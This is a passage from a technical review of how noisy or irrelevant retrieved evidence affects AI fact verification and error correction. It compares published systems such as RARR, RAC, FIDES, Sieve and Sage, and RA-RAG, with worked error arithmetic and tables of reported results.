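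The system needs a rule for turning several pieces of evidence into one decision. Wang and colleagues had their annotators set aside irrelevant evidence first. The annotators then left a claim alone if the remaining evidence supported it and edited it if that evidence refuted it. When the evidence conflicted, they weighed the reliability of the sources and the number on each side, and edited the claim only if the case against it was stronger. This rule works only if the annotator or model recognises irrelevant evidence. A model that mistakes an irrelevant passage for a refutation counts it against the claim, and three copies of one outdated page count as three pieces of evidence.

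*Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021) required a corrected sentence to make sense alone, to have support in the retrieved evidence, and to address the original error. Changing "France is in South America" to "France is a republic" fails the third requirement. Evidence supports the new sentence, but the sentence doesn't correct France's location. Irrelevant passages make this mistake easy because they supply many true statements about the same subject.

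In that early test, systems were expected to change every claim, even one that agreed with the evidence. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) argues that such claims need no edit. It also gives systems gold evidence, so they cannot score by guessing a correction that their passages do not support.

### Three errors and their arithmetic

Noise can cause three errors in a corrected text:

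- A false statement survives, perhaps because the top passage repeats the same mistake.
- The system overwrites a true statement, as when an outdated page contradicts the Eiffel Tower's current height.
- The system flags a false statement correctly but replaces it with another falsehood, such as a figure from a page about a different tower.

Suppose that a text has c correct statements and w wrong ones. The verifier flags a share r of the wrong statements and a share f of the correct ones, and a share q of the rewrites of wrong statements are right. The system then repairs wrq errors. If every false alarm spoils a true statement, it also adds cf new ones, so the expected number of errors afterwards is

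$$w(1-rq)+cf$$

The table applies this to 16 correct and 4 wrong statements. The rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Accurate system | Error-prone system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate r | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate f | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Share of good rewrites q | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False statements missed | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| False statements replaced by other falsehoods | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| True statements overwritten | 0.8 | 3.2 |
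| Errors afterwards (4 before) | 1.9 | 5.5 |

More than half of the error-prone system's final errors are statements that were originally true. Correction reduces errors only if rq/f, the rate of fixing wrong statements divided by the rate of making correct ones wrong, is greater than c/w, the ratio of correct to wrong statements in the original text. For a given fix rate, a more accurate text therefore requires a lower rate of false alarms. The ratio c/w is 4 here, but it would be 19 in a text with 19 correct statements and 1 wrong one. The accurate system's rq/f is 14.4, so it would raise the expected number of errors in that text from 1 to 1.23.

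Running the system again does not remove the problem. If the rates stayed the same in every round, the number of errors among 20 statements would approach 20f/(f + rq), which is 1.3 for the accurate system and 6.5 for the error-prone one. Even a text that started without errors would approach that level. In practice, the system would probably retrieve the same distractor in each round, so the rounds would not be independent.

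The formula can be too pessimistic because a corrector may reread the evidence and leave a wrongly flagged sentence unchanged. It also treats the rates as separate, although the same distractor can both trigger a false alarm and supply the false replacement.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) comes close to measuring all three errors. It tests a system that uses the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology to answer cardiology questions, checks its answers and rewrites what its verifier refutes. After an average of 1.3 rounds of correction, 96% to 99% of the final answers contained no claims flagged by the verifier. But the verifier can be wrong, so an answer without flags may still contain errors.

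In an audit of 160 cases, the original claim was a real error in 59, and 38 of those ended with a clean correction. In another 15 cases, the claim had been right, but the verifier refuted it and the system rewrote it into an error. In 11 more, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the system weakened it until the verifier no longer flagged it.

The first drafts contained 284 errors and the final answers contained 49, so the system was clearly worth running. However, its corrections had introduced 17 of those 49 errors, about a third. The audit attributes the 15 spoiled claims to the verifier rather than the rewriting model, but it remains unclear whether the verifier erred because of irrelevant passages or because it misinterpreted good ones.

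### RARR and the case for verifying first

Many of these systems are modeled on RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It generates questions about a text, searches the web for each question, and makes small edits where the results disagree with the text. Since it needs only a model's output, developers can add it to a model whose parameters are not public. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that correctors that rely on a single search channel inherit its biases and gaps.

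The questions RARR generates can also retrieve irrelevant passages. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer about Mount Rainier as a dangerous volcano, for which one generated question was "How tall is Mount Rainier?" The answer did not mention the mountain's height, so passages about it cannot help check the answer, but the editing step still receives them. Each edit also starts from the result of the last one, so a mistake caused by one bad passage carries forward.

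Li and Flanigan (2024) tried to avoid this in *RAC* by searching once, splitting the answer into single facts and verifying each fact before changing anything. Their verifier labels each fact true, false or not mentioned, and the corrector rewrites only the false ones. If all the retrieved passages are irrelevant and the verifier recognises this, the answer therefore stays the same. Deleting the facts that the documents did not mention gave worse results in preliminary tests.

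The main test used short biographies, scored by the percentage of their facts that Wikipedia supports. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 78.9 when it wrote from memory and 93.4 when it had search results to write from. Li and Flanigan ran RARR with the same model and documents. RARR raised the score of the memory-based biographies to 79.6 but lowered that of the search-based ones to 85.5, more than doubling their share of unsupported facts. RAC raised the scores to 88.2 for the memory-based biographies and 93.7 for the search-based ones.

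They also compared verifying first with sending every statement to the corrector. In this table each model corrects its own biographies.

| Model | From memory | Every fact sent to corrector | Only refuted facts | With search results | Every fact sent to corrector | Only refuted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |
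| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

Correcting every fact helped the small models because about half of what they wrote from memory was wrong, which left many errors to fix and fewer correct facts to damage. Verifying first removed most of that gain, because their verifiers missed most of the errors. In biographies where nine facts in ten were already right, sending every fact to the corrector nearly doubled Llama 2's error rate, from 9.8% to 18.6%. Verifying first prevented that, but it improved those biographies by half a point at most.

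These models are old and small, and the scores don't account for lost content, so a corrector can score higher by dropping doubtful facts. Li and Flanigan found in a manual comparison that RARR tended to lose information.

### One passage per fact

Yan and colleagues' system, FIDES, limits noise by giving the editor only one short chunk of evidence per fact. It splits an answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with names, and breaks each sentence into single facts. For each fact it fetches five web pages, cuts them into four-sentence chunks, reranks the chunks and keeps the best one. A second model call checks whether that chunk conflicts with the fact. If it does, the system edits the answer, for example by changing Mount Rainier's location from Oregon to Washington state.

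Using a single chunk keeps distractors from appearing beside the evidence, but the outcome then depends entirely on the reranker's first choice. On fact-checked claims, even the best setup in Hagström and colleagues' test ranked a useless passage first about one time in six. A single chunk also provides no second source that could reveal a conflict.

Yan and colleagues tested FIDES on 150 questions from each of six question-answering sets. They measured precision as the share of the evidence text that supports at least one sentence of the answer. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, precision before any editing was 0.756 for FIDES and 0.503 for RARR, so about half of the text that RARR collected supported nothing in the answer. Some of that text may still have been useful, because a passage that refutes an error in the answer supports no sentence until the system corrects the error.

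Editing itself had little effect on the scores. On the same questions, the share of the answer that the evidence supported rose from 0.665 to 0.681, and precision fell from 0.756 to 0.751. Neither score measures whether the answer is true. If the reranker picks an outdated page and the editor copies from it, the answer agrees better with its evidence, so the score rises.

In some settings, scores fell after editing, which Yan and colleagues call abnormal editing. They report rates of 43.75% with GPT-3.5 as the editor, 35% with Gemini and with Llama 2 70B, and 20% with Llama 3 70B. These appear to be shares of experimental settings, not of individual edits, since 43.75% is exactly 7 out of 16.

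### Changing the retriever

Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) kept the corrector fixed and varied the search method in *Mask-to-Correct+*. Their method hides one part of a claim at a time and has a language model fill the gap using three retrieved passages. It then picks the version that best combines agreement with the passages and closeness to the original wording. An extended version runs this with four search methods and takes a majority vote.

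In one example, three search methods returned different irrelevant pages for the same claim, "One Dance was by a Mexican". The reference correction replaces "Mexican" with "Canadian", because the song is by the rapper Drake. BM25's top result was about the Mexican Hat Dance. Contriever, a dense retriever, returned a ballet company. RM3, which expands the BM25 query with words from its first results, found a 2003 Canadian film called *One Dance*. A corrector could take "Canadian" from the film page, which is unrelated to the song, and an automatic score would still give it full credit.

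The table gives SARI scores, which compare the words a system added, kept and deleted with those of a reference correction. Higher scores are better. The FEVER test set has 3,882 claims about general knowledge, and the SciFact set has 100 scientific claims. The second column gives the quality of each method's ranking.

| Evidence | nDCG | FEVER, Qwen 2.5 32B | FEVER, Llama 2 70B | SciFact, Qwen 2.5 32B | SciFact, Llama 2 70B |
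|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | – | 43.2 | 45.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| BM25 | 0.577 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| RM3 | 0.589 | 46.5 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| ColBERT (dense) | 0.659 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Contriever (dense) | 0.747 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| BM25 and reranker | 0.612 | 50.4 | 49.2 | 41.7 | 39.7 |
| Vote of four methods | – | 50.7 | 49.4 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
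| Gold evidence | – | 51.3 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |

Adding a reranker to BM25 improved the corrections by 4 to 6 points in every column. The reranked search gave better corrections than Contriever despite a much lower nDCG, so ranking quality was only a rough guide to how useful the passages were to a corrector. On SciFact, correcting with BM25's passages worked no better than a plain prompt without passages, although the plain prompt also lacks the masking step.

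Voting helped slightly on FEVER and hurt on SciFact, where three weaker searches could outvote the best one. One claim gave the number of Mormons in 2017 as 417, when the correct figure in the reference was 15,882,417. At least one search led to the right figure, but the vote produced 64,123.

In a different kind of failure, the system kept the false claim "The Giver is a TV show" instead of the correct "The Giver is a film" because its scoring rewards staying close to the original. The model that checks agreement with the passages gave the false version 0.975 out of 1, so its score barely helped to distinguish the two.

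With the reranked search, verifying first lowered the scores from 50.4 to 49.8 for Qwen on FEVER and from 39.7 to 34.3 for Llama on SciFact. That fits the results on biographies written from memory, since nearly 60% of these claims were false and a missed error did more harm than a false alarm.

### Gold evidence against retrieved evidence

Santra and colleagues' table is also one of the few direct comparisons of correction with gold and with retrieved passages. The best single search came within 0.4 to 2 points of gold evidence, while BM25 alone was 5 to 7 points below it. They write that all models did better with gold evidence, but three of the systems they compared did worse with it on SciFact, which may reflect how small that set is.

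Li and Flanigan ran a similar comparison, using the Wikipedia biographies themselves as the perfect documents. Text that GPT-3.5 had written from memory scored 88.2 after correction with search results and 88.4 after correction with the perfect documents. When the model had the perfect documents before it wrote, it scored 97.6, and correction raised that only to 97.8. Good evidence helped far more before the writing than after it. The corrector, rather than the search, seems to have limited correction in this test.

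As with verdicts, replacing gold evidence with search results does not isolate the effect of noise. A single score also does not separate true statements that were wrongly changed from errors that were missed. Li and Flanigan came closest to testing noise separately when they skipped the step that filters retrieved documents. The final score after correction was 93.5 without the filter and 93.6 with it. However, a search for a named person mostly returns pages about that person, so this is weak evidence about claims that attract hard distractors.

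In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) removed the search step. They inserted errors into answers about company finances and had models find and repair them using a document known to contain the answer. Any failure is therefore in detecting or rewriting the errors. The table gives the scores after editing, as judged by three models.

| Editor | Judge: Llama Scout | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo |
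|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.8 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 69.2 | 78.4 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 86.0 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 91.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini corrected almost nothing even when given the right document, so a poor correction is not by itself evidence of a poor search. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia, the fine-tuned Phi-4 was better than o3 at detecting errors but clearly worse at correcting them. The formula has to include both r and q because detection and rewriting are separate skills. The errors were artificial, and natural ones may be harder to find.

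### When self-correction adds errors

In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a case where self-correction made the output worse. A 7-billion-parameter model described photographs, then over several rounds criticised its description while looking at the photograph again and revised it. The descriptions' similarity to human captions fell from 0.588 to 0.528, far more than chance would explain. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph rose from 7% to 8%, which is about as much as the results vary between runs. With stronger models, this share rose from 8% to 10.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed at 12% for GPT-5.5 and fell from 3% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

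The researchers blame the step in which the model reads its flawed description and the picture together, because the description biases how it interprets the picture. They tested this on 1,000 photographs that lacked a commonly expected object, such as a beach without an umbrella. When the model wrote feedback while looking at both, the feedback mentioned the absent object 5% of the time. Their method, TIGER, has the model list facts from the picture and from the description separately, then scores each claim in the description and repairs the riskiest. TIGER's feedback mentioned the absent object 2% of the time, and the method cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object to 5%.

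This applies only partly to fact-checking, because the evidence was the picture itself, with no search and no irrelevant passages. The same mechanism could still affect text correction, since a model given a false claim beside a vague passage may treat the passage as support for the claim. The equivalent remedy would be to extract the facts from the passages before showing the model the claim, but the study did not test this on retrieved passages.

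Zhao and colleagues deliberately added facts from other pictures to the list of evidence, equal to 30% of its length. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose only from 5.0% to 5.3%. However, the added facts were random rather than hard distractors, and the model could look at the original picture again in every round, whereas a fact-checker that has retrieved the wrong pages has no equivalent source to return to.

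### Searching for evidence that contradicts

The pages most similar to a false statement are often those that repeat it. A corrector needs a passage about the same subject and relation that gives a different answer. TIGER scores passages by multiplying how well the subject and relation match by how much the answers differ. For "One Dance was by a Mexican", Drake's page scores high, while a page that repeats the error scores zero because the answers agree, and a page about the Mexican Hat Dance scores low because the subject is wrong.

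*HART* (Liang, 2026) searches for this kind of counter-evidence to errors in model-written text. It ranks documents by similarity, using embedding vectors and then a standard reranker, and neither step measures disagreement. The method works because Liang built the collection's 34,943 documents from evidence that a language model had selected to contradict the errors in the dataset, so the nearest document usually does contradict the statement. HART ranked the right evidence first for 80% of the errors in text from a Qwen model and 75% in text from a Mistral model, compared with about 10% for BM25. On the open web, copies of the error would compete with the counter-evidence for the top rank.

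The test measured only retrieval, not rewriting, and every query was a known error. It therefore did not measure the false-alarm rate, which is the result most likely to get worse. When a statement is true, a search that favours disagreement would also favour an outdated page that contradicts it over a current page that supports it.

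## Trials of filtering, source selection and abstention

Most remedies for noise change the evidence that a verifier or corrector receives. Researchers have tried choosing passages by their effect on the model, rejecting sets that contain a misleading passage, weighting sources by their record, and withholding results when the reranker's scores are poor. Nearly all the trials used questions instead of claims, and most remedies discard some good evidence along with the noise.

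### Keeping the passages that make a model more certain

Instead of scoring how well a passage matches the query, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, score its effect on the model that will read it, a method they call Information Gain Pruning. The model first starts to answer the question with no passage, for at most 32 tokens. At each step t, the software takes the K = 128 likeliest next tokens and computes their entropy Hₜ, which is zero if the model is sure of the next token and highest if all 128 are equally likely. Averaging over the T steps gives an uncertainty U between 0 and 1. The software then repeats the run with one passage d in the prompt, and the passage's gain is the drop in uncertainty:

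$$U=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t}{\log K},\qquad \text{gain}(d)=U(q)-U(q\mid d)$$

The system drops every passage whose gain falls below a threshold, sorts the rest by gain and passes on at most k of them.

Song and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B on five question-answering sets, searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages over the five sets after a BM25 search. The score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

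| Selection after BM25 | Score, k = 1 | Prompt tokens, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Prompt tokens, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 217 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Cross-encoder reranker | 0.274 | 216 | 0.286 | 837 |
| Sorted by gain, nothing dropped | 0.249 | 216 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Gain of at least 0 | 0.282 | 191 | 0.310 | 511 |
| Gain of at least 0.05 | 0.312 | 115 | 0.322 | 203 |

The first three rows have the same prompt length at k = 5, which implies that each method received the same five candidates and could only reorder them. The right half of the table therefore compares pruning with reordering, not with a reranker that picks five passages out of 50.

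The prompt lengths also indicate how much the method prunes. Each passage adds about 155 tokens, and the rest of the prompt takes about 62. An average of 115 tokens at k = 1 therefore means the model received a passage for only about a third of the questions and answered the others from parametric knowledge. The same calculation gives about a fifth for TriviaQA, where Qwen 2.5 7B can already answer most of the questions without passages, and half for PopQA, where it can answer few. Song and colleagues do not report a score for the model with no passages at all, so some of the gain may come from searching less. A fact-checker can't use that part of the gain, because it needs a passage to cite for its verdict.

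Pruning also removed passages that annotators had marked as relevant. On 2,724 questions with relevance labels, nDCG fell from 0.082 to 0.046 at k = 5, while the answer score rose from 0.230 to 0.268. The threshold of 0.05 comes from a sweep over the same datasets used for the results, and scores peaked near it. A threshold of 0 needs no tuning and still gained 0.022 at k = 5, about two thirds as much as the threshold of 0.05. The token savings cover only the final prompt and exclude the method's other model runs, one for each candidate passage and one with no passages.

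Song and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can also reduce uncertainty. In an illustration with invented probabilities for the Eiffel Tower claim, a verifier with no passage gives "supported" 0.6 and "refuted" 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.97 for two options. The older page, which gives 324 metres, raises "refuted" to 0.95 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.29, a gain of 0.68. The news report, which lacks the month, raises "supported" to only 0.85, a gain of 0.36. The outdated page therefore ranks first, and at k = 1 it is the only passage the verifier reads. This problem is probably common, since hard distractors by definition make a model commit to an answer.

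Good evidence can also have a negative gain. If the verifier starts out 95% sure that the claim is false, because its training data gave the old height, a report that lowers this to 50% raises its uncertainty by 0.71 bits, so the method would drop the report. A fact-checker needs search most when its model is confident but out of date, and in those cases a score based on certainty favours evidence that agrees with the model.

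### Choosing passages as a group

Scoring passages one at a time also ignores what the other passages already contain. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose a set of passages from the top 20 search results. The model lists the information the question requires, finds the passages that supply each piece, and then picks the set, of any size, that covers them best. GPT-4o generated the training examples from 40,000 web-search questions.

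The idea suits claims with several parts. Checking the Eiffel Tower claim takes one passage with the height of 330 metres and another with the date, but a reranker could return two near-copies of one news story. Lee and colleagues tested only questions, not claims, but the questions need facts from more than one document. The table gives exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA and accuracy on MultiHopRAG, in per cent, after a dense search. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote every answer.

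| Selection from the top 20 | Passages kept | HotpotQA | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the search | 5 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| BGE reranker | 5 | 32.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 5 | 33.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama reranker, same base model and teacher | 5 | 34.7 | 43.9 |
| Set selection, no written reasoning | 3.4 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Set selection, listing requirements | 2.9 | 36.6 | 47.1 |

The reranker in the fourth row is the fairest comparison because it had the same base model and teacher. Set selection beat it by two to three points while using about 40% fewer passages. Listing the requirements added little, so most of the improvement seems to come from letting the model choose a set of any size. After a BM25 search, GPT-4o as a reranker scored slightly higher than set selection on MultiHopRAG (44.4 against 44.1).

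This remedy does not appear to lose useful passages. On MultiHopRAG, its recall of the gold evidence was 0.37, compared with 0.33 for the BGE reranker's top five and 0.36 for GPT-4o's. Its precision was 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.18. Still, most of the chosen passages were not gold evidence, and nearly two thirds of the gold evidence was missing. The prompt calls for clear and diverse information but includes no instruction to check whether the passages agree, and the older page meets a requirement such as "the height of the tower with its antenna".

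### Rejecting sets that contain a misleading passage

A system can also check the whole set of passages for problems before the model answers. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) separates two reasons to abstain. A set is unanswerable if no passage contains the answer, and distracted if one passage contains it and another is misleading. The Sieve, a classifier with 149 million parameters, takes the question and five passages as input and rejects the set if it classifies it as distracted. Otherwise the Sage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers the question or replies that it is unanswerable.

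To build distracted sets, Won and colleagues had a language model write three kinds of passage. A conflicting passage gives a wrong answer. A negated passage names the right answer but denies it, as in "Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building". An adversarial passage makes a similar statement about a different subject, without contradicting the answer. They mixed these passages into the search results and reordered them all with a BGE reranker. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is the top.

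| Dataset | Passages ranked | Gold | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 24 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| AstroQA (astronomy) | 24 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 4–36 | – | 7.7 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| RealtimeQA (news) | 27–53 | – | 3.0 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| WebQ (web questions) | 8 | – | 3.4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

On both sets with a rank for the gold passage, the reranker put conflicting and negated passages above it on average, and a top five would usually include them. Real noise would probably rank lower, because the language model based these passages on a sentence written to answer the question, so they address it directly. The adversarial passages, which change the subject, often ranked far down the list.

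Won and colleagues then measured the percentage of questions that a language model without special training answered correctly when they altered one passage in a set that contained the answer.

| Dataset | Questions | Unaltered set | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 327 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 54.7 |
| WebQ | 264 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 46.2 |
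| MedQA | 57 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |
| Natural Questions, Google | 30 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 |

Accuracy on the two largest samples fell by 8 and 4 points with a conflicting passage. On MedQA, it fell from 35.1% to 22.8%, or from 20 correct answers to 13. The starting scores are also strangely low. The models that Amiraz and colleagues tested answered about 80% of questions correctly with a gold passage in the prompt, so this prompt or its grading may have lowered the scores. A weak baseline can distort the measured effect of added text, as it did in the dispute over random passages.

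Negated passages raised accuracy on all five sets by 14 to 24 points. Won and colleagues suggest that the model relies on shared words and its own knowledge and overlooks the denial. A passage denying that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building still contains the words "Burj Khalifa", and a grader that looks for the name accepts the answer. Overlooking the denial also explains why a passage denying a wrong answer misled models in the earlier experiments. Negated passages would harm a fact-checker, because a verifier that read one correctly would have a reason to refute a true claim. If it did, its verdict would be marked wrong even if its reply contained the right name.

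The Sieve was trained on 418 answerable and 396 conflicting sets, and the Sage on 8,000 answerable and 800 unanswerable sets. Fact-checking would need fine-tuning on hard distractors with abstention as the target when evidence is missing, and the Sage's training comes close to this. Won and colleagues counted a response as correct if the system answered an answerable set correctly or abstained on a conflicting or unanswerable one. On MedQA the pair scored 68%, against 32% for the untrained model and 49% for a model fine-tuned to do the whole task alone.

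The single fine-tuned model beat the pair on three of the eight datasets, by 79% to 64% on the Wikipedia version of Natural Questions, 75% to 58% on WebQ and 40% to 37% on RAG-Bench. Won and colleagues took the conflicting passages for these three from earlier studies and generated their own for the other five. The Sieve's F1 for spotting distracted sets was 0.74, 0.73 and 0.34 on the three, compared with 0.90 on RealtimeQA and 0.77 to 0.96 on the remaining four. The Sieve may have partly learnt to recognise the style of the team's generated text, although the documents also differ in length and source.

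The pair also refused many questions that it could have answered. It responded to 86% of the answerable questions on MedQA but only 30% on AstroQA. On distracted sets, the pair earns credit for rejecting the gold passage along with the distractor. It also did worse when the number of passages changed. The Sieve was trained on sets of five, and with three or seven the pair's score on the Google version of Natural Questions fell from 80% to about 67%.

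To recover the rejected questions, the system removes each of the five passages in turn and runs the Sieve on the remaining four. If a set passes, the system sends it to the Sage. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7% on the 113 rejected sets from the Google version of Natural Questions, and from 38.0% to 94.3% on the 71 from RealtimeQA. Sending the rejected questions to an agent instead raised accuracy to 71.6% and 77.4%, respectively.

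These are the largest gains in any of the trials, but they may not carry over to real search results. Removing one passage cannot fix a set that contains two copies of the same error. If one passage gives 330 metres and another gives 324, removing either ends the disagreement, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which to keep. The method also has no category for a set in which every passage on the point is misleading, which a search for a newly invented claim may return.

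### Weighing sources by their record

When two passages disagree, a system can compare how often their sources are right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces RA-RAG, which estimates this without human labels. A language model answers each question several times, using passages from one source each time. A second model checks whether the passages support the answer and, if they don't, replaces it with "I don't know". The system then takes a vote over the answers from the different sources. Each run uses different evidence, whereas a vote over reordered passages uses the same evidence in every run.

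The software sets the weights by comparing the sources' answers to a set of test questions, with each source starting with one vote. It computes each source's reliability w, the share of its answers that agree with the winning answer, and gives it a weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. It then repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1, so a source that is nearly always outvoted has almost no influence.

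Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, each covering about 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The software estimated the weights on 200 questions and used them on 1,400 others. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, in per cent, for different numbers of bad sources. RA-RAG consulted at most four sources per question.

| Method | 1 bad source | 3 | 5 | 7 |
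|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search over all sources | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| Equal votes | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Votes weighted by true reliability | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

The estimated weights worked as well as the true ones even when seven of the nine sources were bad. This was possible because each bad source drew its error at random from nine wrong answers, so the bad sources seldom agreed with one another, while the good ones did.

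Copying breaks that condition. Suppose five of nine sources repeat one page that is right 10% of the time, the other four are independently right 90% of the time, and all nine answer every question. In the first vote the copies win on every question, so their estimated reliability is 1.0. The other four agree with them on about one question in ten, so their estimated reliability is 0.1. The weights become 8 for each copy and −0.1 for each of the others, and the next vote has the same result. More test questions would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

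Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so their experiments did not test copying, which is common on the web. The Euronews report on the antenna was a Reuters story, and an error in an agency's text would get one vote for each outlet that ran it. A system could count identical texts as one source, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The weights also apply to whole sources, so an encyclopedia with one outdated page keeps its high weight. Weighting sources would therefore do little against the older Eiffel Tower page.

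The check on each answer may be the more useful part for a fact-checker. When Llama 3 8B answered TriviaQA questions from irrelevant passages alone, it said it did not know the answer 51% of the time, and the check raised this to 91%. The check reduced correct answers only slightly, from 96% to 94%, when the passages were factual. When they contained false information, it reduced wrong answers only from 76% to 71%, because a false passage does support the false answer.

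RA-RAG is also the only one of these remedies that its developers tested on claims. They took 492 statements by two politicians from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 244 posts from an account that shares breaking news. GPT-4o mini judged each one from the top 20 Google News results. Its verdicts were right for 94.9% of one politician's claims, 93.2% of the other's and 79.5% of the news account's. Always giving each speaker's more common verdict would have scored 83.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%, so the gain was modest for the news account, whose claims were recent. The search may have returned published fact-checks of the politicians' statements. Hwang and colleagues ran this test to see whether they could estimate a speaker's reliability, and they give no accuracy for an unweighted vote, so the result does not show that weighting sources improved the verdicts.

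### Letting the reranker withhold its results

A system can also stop before any language model reads the passages. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, proposed a method for this that needs only the reranker's scores for ten candidates. Simple versions use the highest score, the spread of the scores, or the gap between the top two. Their own version sorts the ten scores and uses a linear formula, fitted to labelled examples, to predict the quality of the ranking. If the prediction is below a threshold, the system returns nothing.

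On a scale where 0 means abstaining at random and 100 means abstaining first on the queries with the worst rankings, the fitted formula averaged 37 over 22 models and six datasets. The spread and the highest score each averaged about 28, and the gap 22. The formula needed about 40 labelled examples to beat the spread. When the examples came from another dataset, it scored 27.8, below the spread's 30.4. Formulas fitted on scientific papers did worst, at 11.6.

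Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues set a threshold to withhold half of the rankings for questions from a programming site, and on new questions from the same dataset it withheld a share within about two percentage points of half. But the method predicts how well a reranker has ordered the candidate passages, not whether any of them is evidence. In a system that verifies text before correcting it, wrongly withholding the passages would leave the text unchanged, so the only harm would be a missed correction.

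A stricter approach is to judge each passage and keep only those found relevant. Meng and colleagues tested how well eight rerankers do this by measuring their agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They always took the relevance threshold from a different year's test set.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Rank1, a reasoning reranker, scored 0.39 to 0.48, and UMBRELA, a judge that prompts GPT-4o, scored 0.42 to 0.50. Rerankers that do not reason did worse, especially on the newer collections. RankLLaMA-7B fell from 0.40 on the 2019 queries to 0.23 on the 2022 queries. Rank1 did almost as well when Meng and colleagues used its "true" or "false" answer without a threshold.

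With a kappa of 0.43, its result for 2022, Rank1 would still let through many irrelevant passages. About 19% of that year's judged passages were relevant. A filter that kept 60% of the relevant passages and 14% of the others would score about 0.43, and half of what it kept would be irrelevant. Other pairs of rates would give the same kappa, but accepting 14% of irrelevant passages is seven times the 2% rate in the theoretical example. The assessors gave a separate grade to passages that were merely related to the query, and Meng and colleagues counted these as irrelevant, so the task includes telling distractors from evidence.

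Each reranker, when used as a judge, also rated its own rankings highest and those of its own family next. A pipeline that used the same model to rank passages and to judge whether they were good enough would probably accept too many of that model's ranking mistakes.

### The trials on common terms

| Study | Task | Origin of the noise | Threshold | Useful evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Question answering | Real search | Best value from a sweep on the test sets | nDCG fell from 0.082 to 0.046 |
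| Lee and colleagues | Questions needing several documents | Real search | None | None on average |
| Won and colleagues | Question answering | Mostly written by a language model | Default of 0.5 | 14% to 70% of answerable questions refused |
| Hwang and colleagues, simulation | Question answering | Written by a language model | Taken from earlier work | 2 points of accuracy on factual passages |
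| Hwang and colleagues, news | Claim verification | Real search | Taken from earlier work | Not measured |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Ranking | Existing candidate lists | Separate data, same subject | Grows with the share withheld |
| Meng and colleagues | Relevance judgements | Real search | Another year's data | Not reported |

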